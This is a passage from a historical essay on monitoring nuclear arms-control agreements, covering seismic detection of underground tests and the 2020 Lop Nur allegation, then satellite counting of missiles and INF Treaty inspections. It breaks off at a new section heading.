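Teller believed that evaders would always be ahead. He wrote in 1958 that in a contest with the police, "the bootlegger has a great advantage". The argument appears most fully in the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Goal of Peace* (1960), an address almost certainly given by Teller. The speaker said that better instruments would not solve the problem, because the earth is noisy and a more sensitive seismograph picks up more noise too. HARDTACK II had raised the threshold for identifying a test to the full force of the Hiroshima bomb, and a cavity could hide a test of a few kilotons so well that no station would detect it. He concluded that "there are no technical methods to police a test ban." He allowed that research might change this, and said that if it did, the United States should sign a treaty on underground tests.

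Teller also complained that the Bethe Panel had ignored deliberate evasion. This was unfair, because Brown and Bethe had discussed the use of cavities in one of the appendices that Lay circulated, and thought that a tenfold reduction might be possible. In 1959 another panel, under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, also settled on a factor of about ten.

The main reply to Teller was that inspectors did not need to catch every test. Scoville argued that if they inspected all the larger unidentified events and a random selection of smaller ones, no violator "could feel secure against exposure". In 1960 the United States proposed inspecting 30% of unidentified events. If a government hid five tests among those events, inspectors who chose at random and recognised a test site only half the time would have a 56% chance of detecting at least one.

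This reply works only if the stations detect the tests. Nobody would inspect an explosion too muffled to register, so decoupling worried even supporters of a ban. They had to argue that digging a large cavity in secret was difficult and that informers or photographs might reveal it. In 1958 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would rather find a pretext to leave a treaty than risk secret tests, and Scoville agreed.

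The three powers stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union openly broke the moratorium in September 1961 with a series of tests it had obviously been preparing for some time. A monitoring system that detects secret tests gives little protection against a government that secretly prepares to resume testing openly.

### Three inspections or seven

By 1960 both sides had moved some way towards a deal. The United States proposed banning only underground tests of magnitude 4.75 or more, and limiting itself to about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit on condition that everyone also refrained from smaller tests, and later offered three inspections.

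The Berkner Panel had meanwhile persuaded Washington to pay for research. National support for American seismology had been about $0.7 million a year, and the government increased it more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Researchers in the new programme, Project VELA, soon found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 a year, not the 100 that Americans had estimated using records from 1932 and 1936. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that the estimate of unidentified Soviet events above that magnitude fell from between 60 and 100 a year to between 10 and 15.

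Some results pointed the other way. In December 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton nuclear explosion in salt in New Mexico, in a test called GNOME, and treated it as a trial of the methods under discussion. The signals were stronger than expected. But seismic waves travel through the crust at different speeds in different regions, which caused errors in the calculated location and depth. Analysts placed the explosion outside the area that inspectors could have searched under the Soviet proposal. They also put its depth at about 130 kilometres when it was about 350 metres, so they would have classed it as an earthquake.

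After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the gap narrowed again. Moscow, which had rejected all inspections for most of the year, agreed to two or three and to a few sealed automatic seismic stations on its territory. Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections, and by early 1963 Washington had lowered its request to seven.

Neither figure, seven inspections or three, came from a calculation. If only events above magnitude 4.75 counted, seven inspections would have covered roughly half to two thirds of the unidentified ones in a typical year, and three would have covered a fifth to a third. But in 1962 the United States had dropped the magnitude limit in favour of a complete ban. It estimated that there were 50 to 75 unidentified Soviet events of all sizes a year, so seven inspections would have covered at most 14% and three at most 6%. These shares understate the deterrent, because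 the Western draft treaty let the inspecting side pick the most suspicious events.

The two governments also had other reasons to hesitate. The Air & Space Forces Association's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958) reported misgivings in the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to go on developing smaller and cleaner weapons. Better seismographs would not have resolved those misgivings. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban in 1963 even if the two leaders had agreed on a number. The Soviet government objected to inspectors because it feared spying, and that objection would have applied just as much if first motion had worked perfectly.

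In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. He had angrily refused a similar proposal from Eisenhower in 1959. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, tried briefly for a complete ban, and initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It provides for no inspectors or monitoring network, because each side expected to detect violations with its own technical means.

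The ban on tests in space is hard to reconcile with the official reason for leaving out underground ones. A panel under Paul Nitze, then at the Pentagon, had concluded in 1962 that tests in space would be difficult to detect, and according to the 1960 address, a state could hide explosions of up to 500 kilotons there. Governments signed the ban despite this large technical doubt, but would not accept a smaller one about underground tests, which both militaries wanted to continue.

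Teller opposed this treaty too, arguing that the United States needed atmospheric tests to study the effects of weapons. If he gave the 1960 address, he had said three years earlier that the country could safely stop such tests because it would know whether the Russians had also stopped. His objection in 1963 was therefore to the limit itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on conditions that included a large programme of underground testing.

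Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales estimate that Penney's network, which nobody built, would have monitored explosions about a tenth the size of those the United States was asking to monitor in 1963. Nobody could have known that at the time, and seismologists learned much of what they needed to know by recording the tests that the treaty allowed.

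## 1963 to 2026: How small underground tests became detectable

In 1958, fewer than thirty of the seismic stations that detected the two most useful American tests could properly measure the tests' magnitude. Institutions kept their seismograms on paper and rarely shared them, and no single instrument could record both strong and weak signals. The US government began Project Vela in 1959 to address these problems. The Berkner Panel had asked for about $18 million a year for seismology, and Richards and Zavales report that the government spent that much.

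Some of the money bought identical instruments for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. The stations recorded continuously in one format. Because the instruments were identical, analysts could compare a wave's size in two countries without first correcting for differences between machines. Earth scientists also wanted the records for their own research, and used them to support the new theory of plate tectonics.

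On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union conducted its first underground nuclear test, in eastern Kazakhstan. Six of the network's new stations and one in Sweden recorded it, at about magnitude 4.8, but most lists of Soviet tests omitted it until the 1980s. When the US government announced a larger Soviet underground explosion in February 1962, newspapers assumed it was the first.

Vela also paid for arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Analysts shift the records to allow for the time a wave takes to cross the array, then add them together. This strengthens the wave, while the random noise at each instrument partly cancels. With *n* instruments the signal grows *n* times and the noise only √*n* times, so sixteen instruments improve the signal-to-noise ratio fourfold. Kitov (2026) points out in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the real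 gain is smaller. Putting seismometers in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five or ten.

The first American array, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, could detect the equivalent of a 1-kiloton explosion from more than 2,000 miles away, but it could reliably identify only explosions of about 5 kilotons or more. Seismologists could now detect many small events that they could not identify.

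### Comparing two kinds of wave

The first-motion test had turned out to be very unreliable. A better method gave the P-wave and the surface wave separate magnitudes and compared them. The surface wave spreads along the ground and takes about twenty seconds to complete each cycle. In an earthquake, rock slides past rock along a long stretch of fault, which sends out strong surface waves. An explosion is compact and brief and pushes mainly outward, so its surface waves are weak compared with its P-waves.

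In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions that had produced waves of similar strength through the earth's crust. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times as large as the largest from any explosion. A later American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same P-waves would have had a surface-wave magnitude of about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so the explosion's surface waves were about 1/160 the size of those from such an earthquake.

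Few cases were that clear. In Nevada records analysed by 1971, the average gap between earthquakes and explosions was 0.8 units, a factor of about six, but the two groups remained distinct even below magnitude 4. The comparison also gave positive evidence of an explosion, which first motion could not provide.

Seismologists could identify most events without comparing their waves. Lynn Sykes and colleagues found that 90% of events above magnitude 4.5 worldwide had to be earthquakes because they were more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. Seismologists identified the rest by comparing the waves.

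Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the 170 control posts planned at Geneva. They add that the standard network would have needed more stations to detect small events in Europe and Asia, and their conclusion applies to explosions that nobody tried to muffle. Even so, the technical objection to a treaty with a limit around magnitude 4.75 had become much weaker. Governments did not take up a complete ban again until the late 1970s, and then only briefly.

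### A mistaken charge of cheating

In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. To verify it, each government had to estimate the yield of the other's explosions from their seismic magnitude. The Americans had worked out the conversion from their own tests in Nevada, whose yields they knew.

The later formulas for the two countries' main sites, which Richards and Zavales quote, show how badly this could go wrong:

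Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula would convert that magnitude to about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of a P-wave's energy than the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked bigger from a distance than an American one of the same yield.

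American scientists had some warning of this, because the GNOME test of 1961 had shown that the relation between magnitude and yield varied from place to place. The United States eventually corrected for part of the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction too small. In the 1980s the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. The treaty was still waiting for the Senate's consent, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", as Michael Krepon wrote in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. An error in monitoring could therefore block an agreement by making a compliant state appear to be cheating.

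Private scientists got close to the Soviet test site before the American government did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's test site. American seismologists had the first one running in Kazakhstan by July. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, so it had a political reason to show that it would admit foreigners.

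The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes, and waves from explosions elsewhere, but no Soviet tests. There were none to record until February 1987, and after that the Soviet authorities had the instruments switched off during each explosion. The records still showed that the ground was quiet and the rock carried waves efficiently, which supported the seismologists who thought the US government was overestimating Soviet yields. The presence of the stations also made it harder to argue that the Soviet government would never allow foreign instruments on its territory.

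The two governments then measured each other's bombs. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists observed a test in Nevada on 17 August and American scientists observed one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock, so the rate at which the cable shortened gave the yield. Seismologists could compare this yield with the magnitude that distant stations recorded for the same explosion.

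The explosion gave the Americans a Soviet test whose yield they had measured themselves, though one test could not establish the yield of every earlier one. That same year the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. The two sides agreed on new rules for measuring large tests on site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. By then each side had carried out roughly another 300 underground tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German foreign-policy institute SWP.

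The yield dispute also casts doubt on a compromise the superpowers discussed in 1960, a limit of magnitude 4.75. That limit would have allowed American tests of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but Soviet tests of only about 2.5 kilotons in Kazakhstan. Neither side knew this when Moscow accepted the number.

### A ban on every test

A comprehensive ban took until 1996 mainly because governments still wanted to test, as designers relied on explosions to develop new warheads. The end of the Cold War, rather than better seismology, changed that. Congress imposed a moratorium on American testing in 1992, and in November 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to draft a treaty.

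China and France announced during the talks that they needed more tests first (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). The conference worked by consensus, but its negotiations ended in August 1996 without reaching it, largely because India objected. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small.

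The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network will have 337 facilities when complete. They include 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which supply it on request. Other stations detect sound in the oceans and low-pitched sound in the air, and some sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Only the radioactive traces can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The CTBTO in Vienna runs the network, passes its data to governments and filters out obvious earthquakes, but governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

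Small events needed another method, because their surface waves are too weak to measure far away. Within about 1,500 kilometres, seismologists can compare high-frequency P-waves with S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Earthquakes produce relatively more S-wave energy than explosions do, because rock slides along a fault. Richards (2000), in *Seismology and CTBT Verification*, reports that this comparison worked down to magnitude 3 and perhaps lower. In a preliminary trial, it ruled out more than 60% of events of magnitude 3.5 or greater as explosions.

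The method needs nearby stations, which the superpowers had refused each other for decades and the treaty's network provides. It does not distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Mines usually fire many small charges a fraction of a second apart, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the waves, but a single large chemical charge can look just like a small nuclear test.

North Korea's nuclear tests have been the clearest trials of the network. Its stations detected all six tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton and took place when the network was far from complete. The network was less dependable at proving that the explosions were nuclear. A station in Canada detected radioactive xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, but the network found none after the 2009 test and took more than seven weeks to find any after the February 2013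 test. North Korea also announced its tests and used a known site, so these results are little guide to how well the network would detect tests that a government tried to hide.

By February 2026 the network had 307 certified facilities and could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to CTBTO (2026). In 1959 the Americans had expected the planned Geneva network to identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, a threshold forty times as high. The network's coverage of the oceans became complete for the first time later in 2026, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

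The treaty is still not in force. All 44 named states with nuclear capabilities must ratify it first, and nine ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Some senators worried about the reliability of American warheads without testing, a concern that seismic monitoring could not address. Others said cheating would be too easy, and the majority leader repeated the mistaken claim that a 70-kiloton test could pass for a 1-kiloton one. Richards calculated that muffling a 70-kiloton test that much would require a cavity about 200 metres across and roughly a kilometre down. He thought secret testing on a useful scale would need a multibillion-dollar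 effort by a state that already had experience of underground tests.

China is such a state.

### 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the explosion in a cavity, the method Latter had proposed in 1959, and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave the evidence: a magnitude 2.75 seismic event recorded by a station at Makanchi, in Kazakhstan, around 450 miles away. "There is very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", he said (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw would not say whether the United States had other intelligence.

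China called the charge "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American tests would resume "on an equal basis" with those of other countries.

The Kazakh formula gives a rough yield for the supposed explosion. If 2.75 = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, then log Y is about −2.27, and Y is 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tonnes. If a cavity muffled the explosion, the true yield was larger by the factor of muffling. The highest factor on record is 70, in salt in the United States, but China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. The National Academies estimated a factor of 20 to 40 for rock, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). Kitov gives 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities, which are easier to dig than spherical ones.

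| Assumed muffling | Implied yield |
|---|---|
| None | about 5 tonnes |
| 5 to 10 times (tunnel-like cavity) | about 27 to 54 tonnes |
| 20 to 40 times (cavity in rock) | about 110 to 220 tonnes |
| 70 times (cavity in salt) | about 380 tonnes |

None of these figures is reliable. Seismologists derived the formula from explosions hundreds or thousands of times larger than 5 tonnes, at a site more than 1,000 kilometres from Lop Nur. The published magnitude of 2.75 may also be on a different scale from the one the formula uses. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change the yield by a factor of 2.5. The Nevada formula would give 36 tonnes before any muffling, almost seven times as much. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, estimated 3 to 15 tonnes, and the State Department estimated 10 tonnes.

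The National Academies thought that tests below 100 tonnes could help with warhead safety and simple low-yield bombs, while tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help a state pursue improved designs. China has carried out only 45 known tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it has more to learn from each new test.

### What the stations can show

The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing on that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February it said that there were two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that "with this data alone" nobody could assess their cause with confidence. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) describes the change as unexplained, though the two statements do not strictly conflict.

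The reported positions are not much help. They are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. If both signals came from one cavity, at least one position must be wrong by 30 kilometres or more. NORSAR said it could not locate the source precisely because it had a usable signal from only one station.

SWP nevertheless places the source beneath the test site and argues that the double signal fits neither an ordinary earthquake nor a typical mining blast. SWP suggests that an explosion went off in a cavity, which then collapsed. That is possible, although a cavity muffles an explosion best when its walls hold. NORSAR agreed that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, as they would be for an explosion, but said that small earthquakes can look the same at a single station. On the public evidence, NORSAR's caution seems right. Even proof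 of an explosion would not show whether it was chemical or nuclear, and nobody has reported radioactive debris.

Satellite pictures have not settled the matter either. By Richards's rule for hard rock, a well-muffled test of 200 tonnes would need a spherical cavity about 29 metres across, and digging it would leave some 13,000 cubic metres of rock to dispose of. Analysts have seen new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur, but similar work goes on at the American and Russian sites. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive for or against the charge.

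Seismologists can detect more events with existing stations by searching their records for signals that closely match those of an earlier event in the same place. This method can find signals too faint to stand out from the noise, and it lowers the detection threshold about tenfold. Kitov used it on data from 21 to 23 June 2020 and found 30 likely events in the region, 12 of them on the 22nd. The official bulletin listed one. Kitov thought the official analysts might have missed the alleged test, but he did not identify any of the 30 as that event, and most of them occurred at hours that suggested mining and other industry. Detecting more small events also gives seismologists more to explain, much as Teller had complained about sensitive instruments in 1960.

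Better evidence probably exists in China, where the earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers. The network's records are mostly closed to foreigners, but Paul Richards says in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that they could settle the matter. The Biden administration had invited observers from the other four long-established nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion there, with radioactive tracers, to learn how to detect muffled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

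No foreseeable instrument will verify the ban down to zero yield. Under the American interpretation, an experiment with plutonium is legal as long as it stops short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. SWP compares the nuclear energy from a legal American experiment to that of 0.1 milligrams of TNT. An experiment that went just past the legal limit could still be far too weak for any distant station to detect. Supporters of the treaty therefore have to argue that such experiments have limited military use, and opponents have to argue that any advantage is too much. A much better monitoring network would not settle this dispute, because it is about how much doubt to accept.

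For larger suspected tests, the treaty provides for on-site inspection. A request needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council, whereas in 1958 Moscow wanted a veto. Inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across, which is too small to include both positions reported for June 2020. They could look for a cavity by measuring gravity, electrical resistance and how artificial vibrations travel through the ground. They would have to arrive quickly to find short-lived gases such as xenon-133, half of which decays in about five days, but a cavity could still be there years later.

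In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The experts cannot demand a real inspection at Lop Nur or in Nevada until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force.

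## 1960 to 2026: Counting missiles from space, then on the ground

In 1955 Khrushchev rejected Open Skies, which would have let American aircraft photograph the Soviet Union, but he could not stop satellites from doing so. In August 1960 an American reconnaissance satellite dropped a capsule of film back through the atmosphere, and an aircraft caught it by its parachute. The first pictures showed little smaller than about ten metres across, but they were good enough to find missile bases. In 1961 American analysts cut their estimate of deployed Soviet long-range missiles to between 10 and 25, far fewer than many officials had feared. The Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites from 1962.

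Long-range missiles need launchers, and launchers are hard to hide from satellites. A silo is a deep concrete shaft with its own fence and access road. Building one takes a year or more, during which satellites pass overhead many times. The Soviet Union built its missile submarines at a few known shipyards, and analysts could count the hatches over the missile tubes once a boat was in the water. Analysts could not tell whether a silo was empty or how many spare missiles were in storage. But a spare missile adds little to a first attack without a launcher, so the number of launchers was a fair measure of what each side could fire at short notice.

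Moscow still refused to admit inspectors. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Arms Control* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CSBA, that this led the two governments to rely on national technical means. A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of verifying a deal without entering the other side's territory. On 26 May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). A treaty limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side but did not limit warheads.

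In Article V of the Interim Agreement, which *1972 SALT I* reproduces, each government also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. In 1960, Soviet forces had shot down an American spy plane for taking the same kind of photograph.

Under the ban on concealment, a government could object if its rival put a roof over a construction site, without having to prove what was underneath. But the ban exempted existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always assembled submarines indoors could go on doing so.

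### One launcher, ten warheads

By 1972 the number of launchers was already a poor guide to the number of warheads, because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. These warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), sit under a nose cone inside a silo, so a satellite photograph looks the same whether the missile carries one or ten. Under a freeze on launchers, each side could multiply its warheads without building anything the other would notice.

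This is one reason the 1972 agreement did not limit warheads. Another is that the United States was reluctant to give up its lead in MIRVs. The talks were due to open in autumn 1968 but began a year late, and in that year the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years before the Soviet Union, according to the encyclopaedia entry *SALT Treaties*. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues more generally that American governments kept improving their weapons during the talks to reassure allies and sceptics at home.

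Verification was probably the smaller obstacle. No military would rely on a MIRVed missile it had never flown, and the United States could track Soviet test flights with radars and ships, so a ban on testing MIRVs would have been much easier to monitor than a limit on the number deployed.

The second agreement, SALT II, used this in 1979. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried only one. The treaty wording that Law Insider reproduces applied the same rule to launchers, except those used for tests and training. SALT II set a combined ceiling of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and bombers armed with long-range cruise missiles.

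A separate rule said that a missile of an existing type could carry no more warheads than the largest number it had carried in a test. An outsider could therefore calculate the most warheads that a country's missiles could legally carry:

maximum = Σ (launchers of each type × most warheads tested on that type)

A country with 300 launchers for a missile tested with ten warheads, and 200 for one tested with six, could have had at most 4,200 warheads, though it might have had far fewer. The method was less accurate than counting the warheads themselves, but it gave an upper limit that could be checked without opening a missile.

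It did require a clear view of the tests. A missile in flight radios measurements back to its designers, and American listening stations recorded these signals to learn what it carried and how it performed. The Soviet Union began encrypting the signals. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended SALT II's chances in the Senate, so the United States never ratified it, but both sides had mostly kept to it. When Reagan abandoned it in 1986, he cited encryption as one of the Soviet violations, along with a forbidden new missile and too many launchers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

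By then weapons were also becoming harder to monitor by satellite. The Soviet SS-20, a missile that could reach all of Western Europe, travelled on a truck and could leave its base between one satellite pass and the next. Cruise missiles were small enough to fit in a shed. The Los Angeles Times (1987) pointed out that better satellites had made the treaties of the 1960s and 1970s possible, but that nobody could count on further improvements to find mobile missiles. American negotiators therefore went back to demanding inspectors.

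### The Soviet Union admits inspectors

Even experts expected little from inspection. Krass wrote in SIPRI's *Verification* (1985) that it had serious political and technical limitations, which many in the West failed to appreciate. A CIA (1985) note to the agency's two top officials was more hostile, calling the Soviet Union "neurotic about secrecy" and asking why anyone would want a deal so detailed that only inspectors could verify it.

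The first agreement to admit inspectors concerned military exercises. In January 1984, 35 countries began meeting in Stockholm to discuss how to make a surprise attack in Europe harder. NATO wanted governments to announce large exercises in advance and let inspectors check them. The Soviet side preferred general pledges, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and strongly opposed inspection.

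Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* reconstructs the last months of the talks from Western archives. By June 1986, British officials were ready to make concessions on inspection, and West German diplomats proposed replacing it with better access for invited observers. The two governments then drafted a compromise that left out inspection.

On 26 June, Gorbachev took the unusual step of inviting his Stockholm negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, to a meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, opposed letting inspectors in. Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky, and in late August Akhromeyev had to go to Stockholm to announce the concession himself. He wore civilian clothes for the speech and changed into uniform to answer reporters' questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of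 Stockholm Talks*.

From 1 January 1987 any participating state could demand to inspect military activities on another's territory, and the host could not refuse unless it had already accepted three inspections that year. Lundin, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, calls this a breakthrough in principle, though so few visits could do little to prevent an attack. He adds that military establishments resisted it in several countries, "not only in Moscow". In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1986), Reagan said that treaties reducing weapons would need very different inspections, but that inspections under the new rules would provide useful experience.

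The next agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, did reduce weapons. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In March 1987, the United States had proposed inspections at "any time and place". The National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records from both sides, reports that the Americans were surprised when the Soviets accepted. When Secretary of State George Shultz raised verification in Moscow in April, Gorbachev offered more verification than the United States was prepared to accept.

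### Politics or technology

The timing suggests that the Soviet Union accepted inspection for political reasons. Soviet diplomats rejected inspection in 1984 and accepted it in 1986. No new instrument appeared in those years that would have made a foreign inspector less intrusive, but the leadership changed. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the negotiator at the conference with overcoming resistance from the KGB and the military. Hotta also rejects the idea that the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 was decisive.

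Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting agreements. He needed calmer relations with the West to pursue reform at home. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that the Soviet Union had to make a major offer soon, because the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and his term was running out. Yakovlev based his case mostly on American domestic politics and said little about Soviet security.

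Rose Gottemoeller, who later negotiated New START, gives more weight to military pressure. In *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* she argues that Moscow agreed to the INF Treaty because new American missiles in Western Europe could destroy its command posts almost without warning. This helps explain why the Soviet military supported the treaty, but it explains Moscow's change of position on inspection less well. The Soviet Union first responded to those missiles, in late 1983, by walking out of the talks.

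Technology probably had an indirect influence. American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile bases for a quarter of a century, so inspections would expose fewer secrets in 1987 than in 1955. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, satellite photographs had already revealed much of what a Soviet general might fear inspectors would learn. Mobile missiles had also made Washington less willing to sign an agreement without inspections.

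### Washington retreats from "anywhere, anytime"

Once the Soviet Union seemed likely to agree to inspections, American officials began to think about Soviet inspectors in the United States. The strictest plans considered included inspections at two hours' notice and six teams of 100 inspectors stationed permanently in each country, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. Inspectors could have entered any building suspected of producing banned missiles, including private factories working on unrelated weapons.

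Time magazine reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the proposal because they feared Moscow might accept it. A Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors walking through a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Some hard-liners had supported strict inspection hoping it would make the Soviet Union reject a treaty. In August 1987 American negotiators in Geneva dropped most of the demand and asked for short-notice inspections at only a few facilities.

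The administration said it no longer needed the stricter rules because both sides had now agreed to scrap every missile of this class worldwide, leaving no legal factories or bases to inspect. A complete ban did simplify the work, but conservatives such as Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that it did not help find a missile hidden where no inspector could enter.

Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's special adviser on arms control, conceded the point in a December 1987 speech, now in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States was "not in our own interests". For decades American officials had treated the same objection from Moscow as a sign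 of bad faith.

Nitze defended the treaty by arguing that a hidden missile would be of little use, because the Soviet Union could not test it, train crews to fire it or maintain bases for it without the United States noticing. This is a good argument about a secret force kept for many years, since missiles decay and crews forget, but it is weaker for the first year or two, when old missiles still work and trained crews are still in the army.

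The argument mattered because Americans disagreed about how many missiles there were to begin with. Moscow declared about 650 SS-20s. In an article kept in the same file, the New York City Tribune cited unnamed sources in reporting that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, at a meeting in January 1988, asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower an estimate that exceeded Moscow's figure. Inspectors could confirm that the declared missiles existed, but they had no right to search the rest of the country for others.

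### What the INF inspectors did

Inspections began on 1 July 1988. In the first 60 days, teams of ten carried out baseline inspections, counting what was at each declared site and comparing it with the owner's declaration. There were 130 sites on the Soviet side, including some in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and 31 on the American side, including bases in five Western European countries, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Escorts from the host country accompanied every team.

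Inspectors then watched the Soviet Union destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States destroy 846. When a base closed, they visited it to make sure that nothing banned remained, and in later years they could return at short notice to check that no missiles had come back. In the first year, the two sides had the right to more than 340 inspections. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency for the work and expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

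Continuous monitoring at a factory gate was the most unusual part. The Votkinsk plant in Russia had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that also travelled on a truck. The Moscow Times explains that the SS-25 was slightly larger and could have concealed an SS-20 leaving the plant. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived at Votkinsk and checked everything that left and was big enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Neither team needed to inspect the production lines, because a finished missile had to leave through the gate.

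An official of the American inspection agency stressed in a talk published by the National Academies that the inspection system was in no way "an anyplace, anytime" system. Inspectors could visit only the 133 sites the treaty listed and look only for the missiles it covered. Within those limits, the system worked well. Two former directors of the agency wrote in Defense One (2020) that "inspections that were once dismissed as impossible become routine".

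The inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were eliminated. The ban continued, and some time after 2010 the United States discovered that Russia was developing a new missile that violated it. Gottemoeller raised the missile with Russian officials more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, but they never acknowledged that it existed. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

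Gottemoeller may be right that the end of inspections left the treaty vulnerable to violation, but the old inspections might not have caught this missile. They covered sites associated with the missiles of the 1980s, and Russia could have worked elsewhere. American intelligence discovered the violation without inspections, and the discovery did not bring Russia back into compliance.

### Looking under the nose cone

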